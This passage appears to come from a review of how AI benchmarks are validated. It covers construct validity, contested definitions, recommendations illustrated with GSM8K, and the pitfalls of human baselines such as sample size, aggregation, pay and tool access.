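| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
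|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness", which researchers define in many ways. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks gave a widely accepted definition.

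The 53.4% is based on a loose criterion, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also approximate, since two experts separately coded 46 of the papers and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. The review left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, where practice could be better or worse.

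Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, measure it without mixing in other abilities, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should explain the limits of any material they reuse and prepare for items to leak into training data. They should also compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

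The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its makers say the problems test informal reasoning, but a model also has to read the text and do the arithmetic. A model that reasons correctly but multiplies wrongly fails for an unintended reason. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an expression such as "(12 + 7) × 48" and letting the scoring program calculate the result, and labelling how much reading and logic each problem needs. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

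Analysing errors probably takes the least work of the eight recommendations for an existing benchmark. Someone can read 100 wrong answers and count how many show a lack of the tested ability. If most of the errors come from misread instructions or formatting, the score is a poor measure of that ability, even if it ranks models consistently.

### What a human baseline adds

A human baseline is the score people achieve on the same items. It gives a model's score a point of comparison and shows whether people with the tested ability can answer the questions. It is particularly useful for construct validity if it also includes people without that ability. For example, physicists should do much better than historians on items like the gas question. If they don't, either the items are too easy to guess or they test something other than physics.

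Researchers disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That suits a test of general abilities, but these adults would probably score close to chance on graduate chemistry, so it would mean little if a model outscored them. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports on three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Separate groups are more informative than one average, although groups of 12 are small.

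Even people with similar training can get very different scores. A model that scored 65% on the OmniVCBench questions would score higher than one of the three biologists who answered them and lower than the other two, so whether it had reached "human level" would depend on which biologist it was compared with.

How researchers combine people's answers matters just as much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time beat people at six of them. For most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote, but for one it was the average of individual scores. Since a majority vote is often more accurate than the individual voters, a model could beat every person in a group and still lose to their combined vote.

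*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well people and models learn the rules of small interactive worlds. Each problem received 20 human attempts, and the paper makes the unusual choice of reporting the 80th-percentile score as "human" performance, on the grounds that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. But if attempts were marked right or wrong, and five of the 20 succeeded on every problem, the average would be 25% and the 80th percentile would be 100%. Reporting both figures would let readers see how much the choice of statistic affects the human score.

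Human baselines also often cover few items. In SuperGLUE's yes-or-no reading task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, and scored 89.0%. A leading system scored 92.4% on the full set. With a sample this small, chance could move the human score by about six points either way, so the system's lead is not good evidence that it was better than people.

Time, pay and tools affect how well people do. Declerck and colleagues found that pay for the SuperGLUE human baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where papers reported it, and suspected that low pay had reduced some scores. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. Their scores are a fair comparison for a model without search, but less so for one with it.

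At the other extreme, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gave people a flexible four-hour limit and let them use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The tasks involved building AI agents, and the better of two human attempts beat the AI system on most of them. This baseline measures what people can do with an AI assistant, not what they can do alone. It is useful to an employer deciding whether to keep a person involved.

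Readers can account for such differences only if papers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for papers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) adds participants' training and controls for inattention and fatigue.

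Publishing each person's answer to each item would be even more useful, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that such data are rarely available with details about the participants. These answers would let researchers check whether people and models find the same items difficult and choose the same distractors. A model that matched physicists' average score but failed the items they found easiest would probably be reaching its answers differently.
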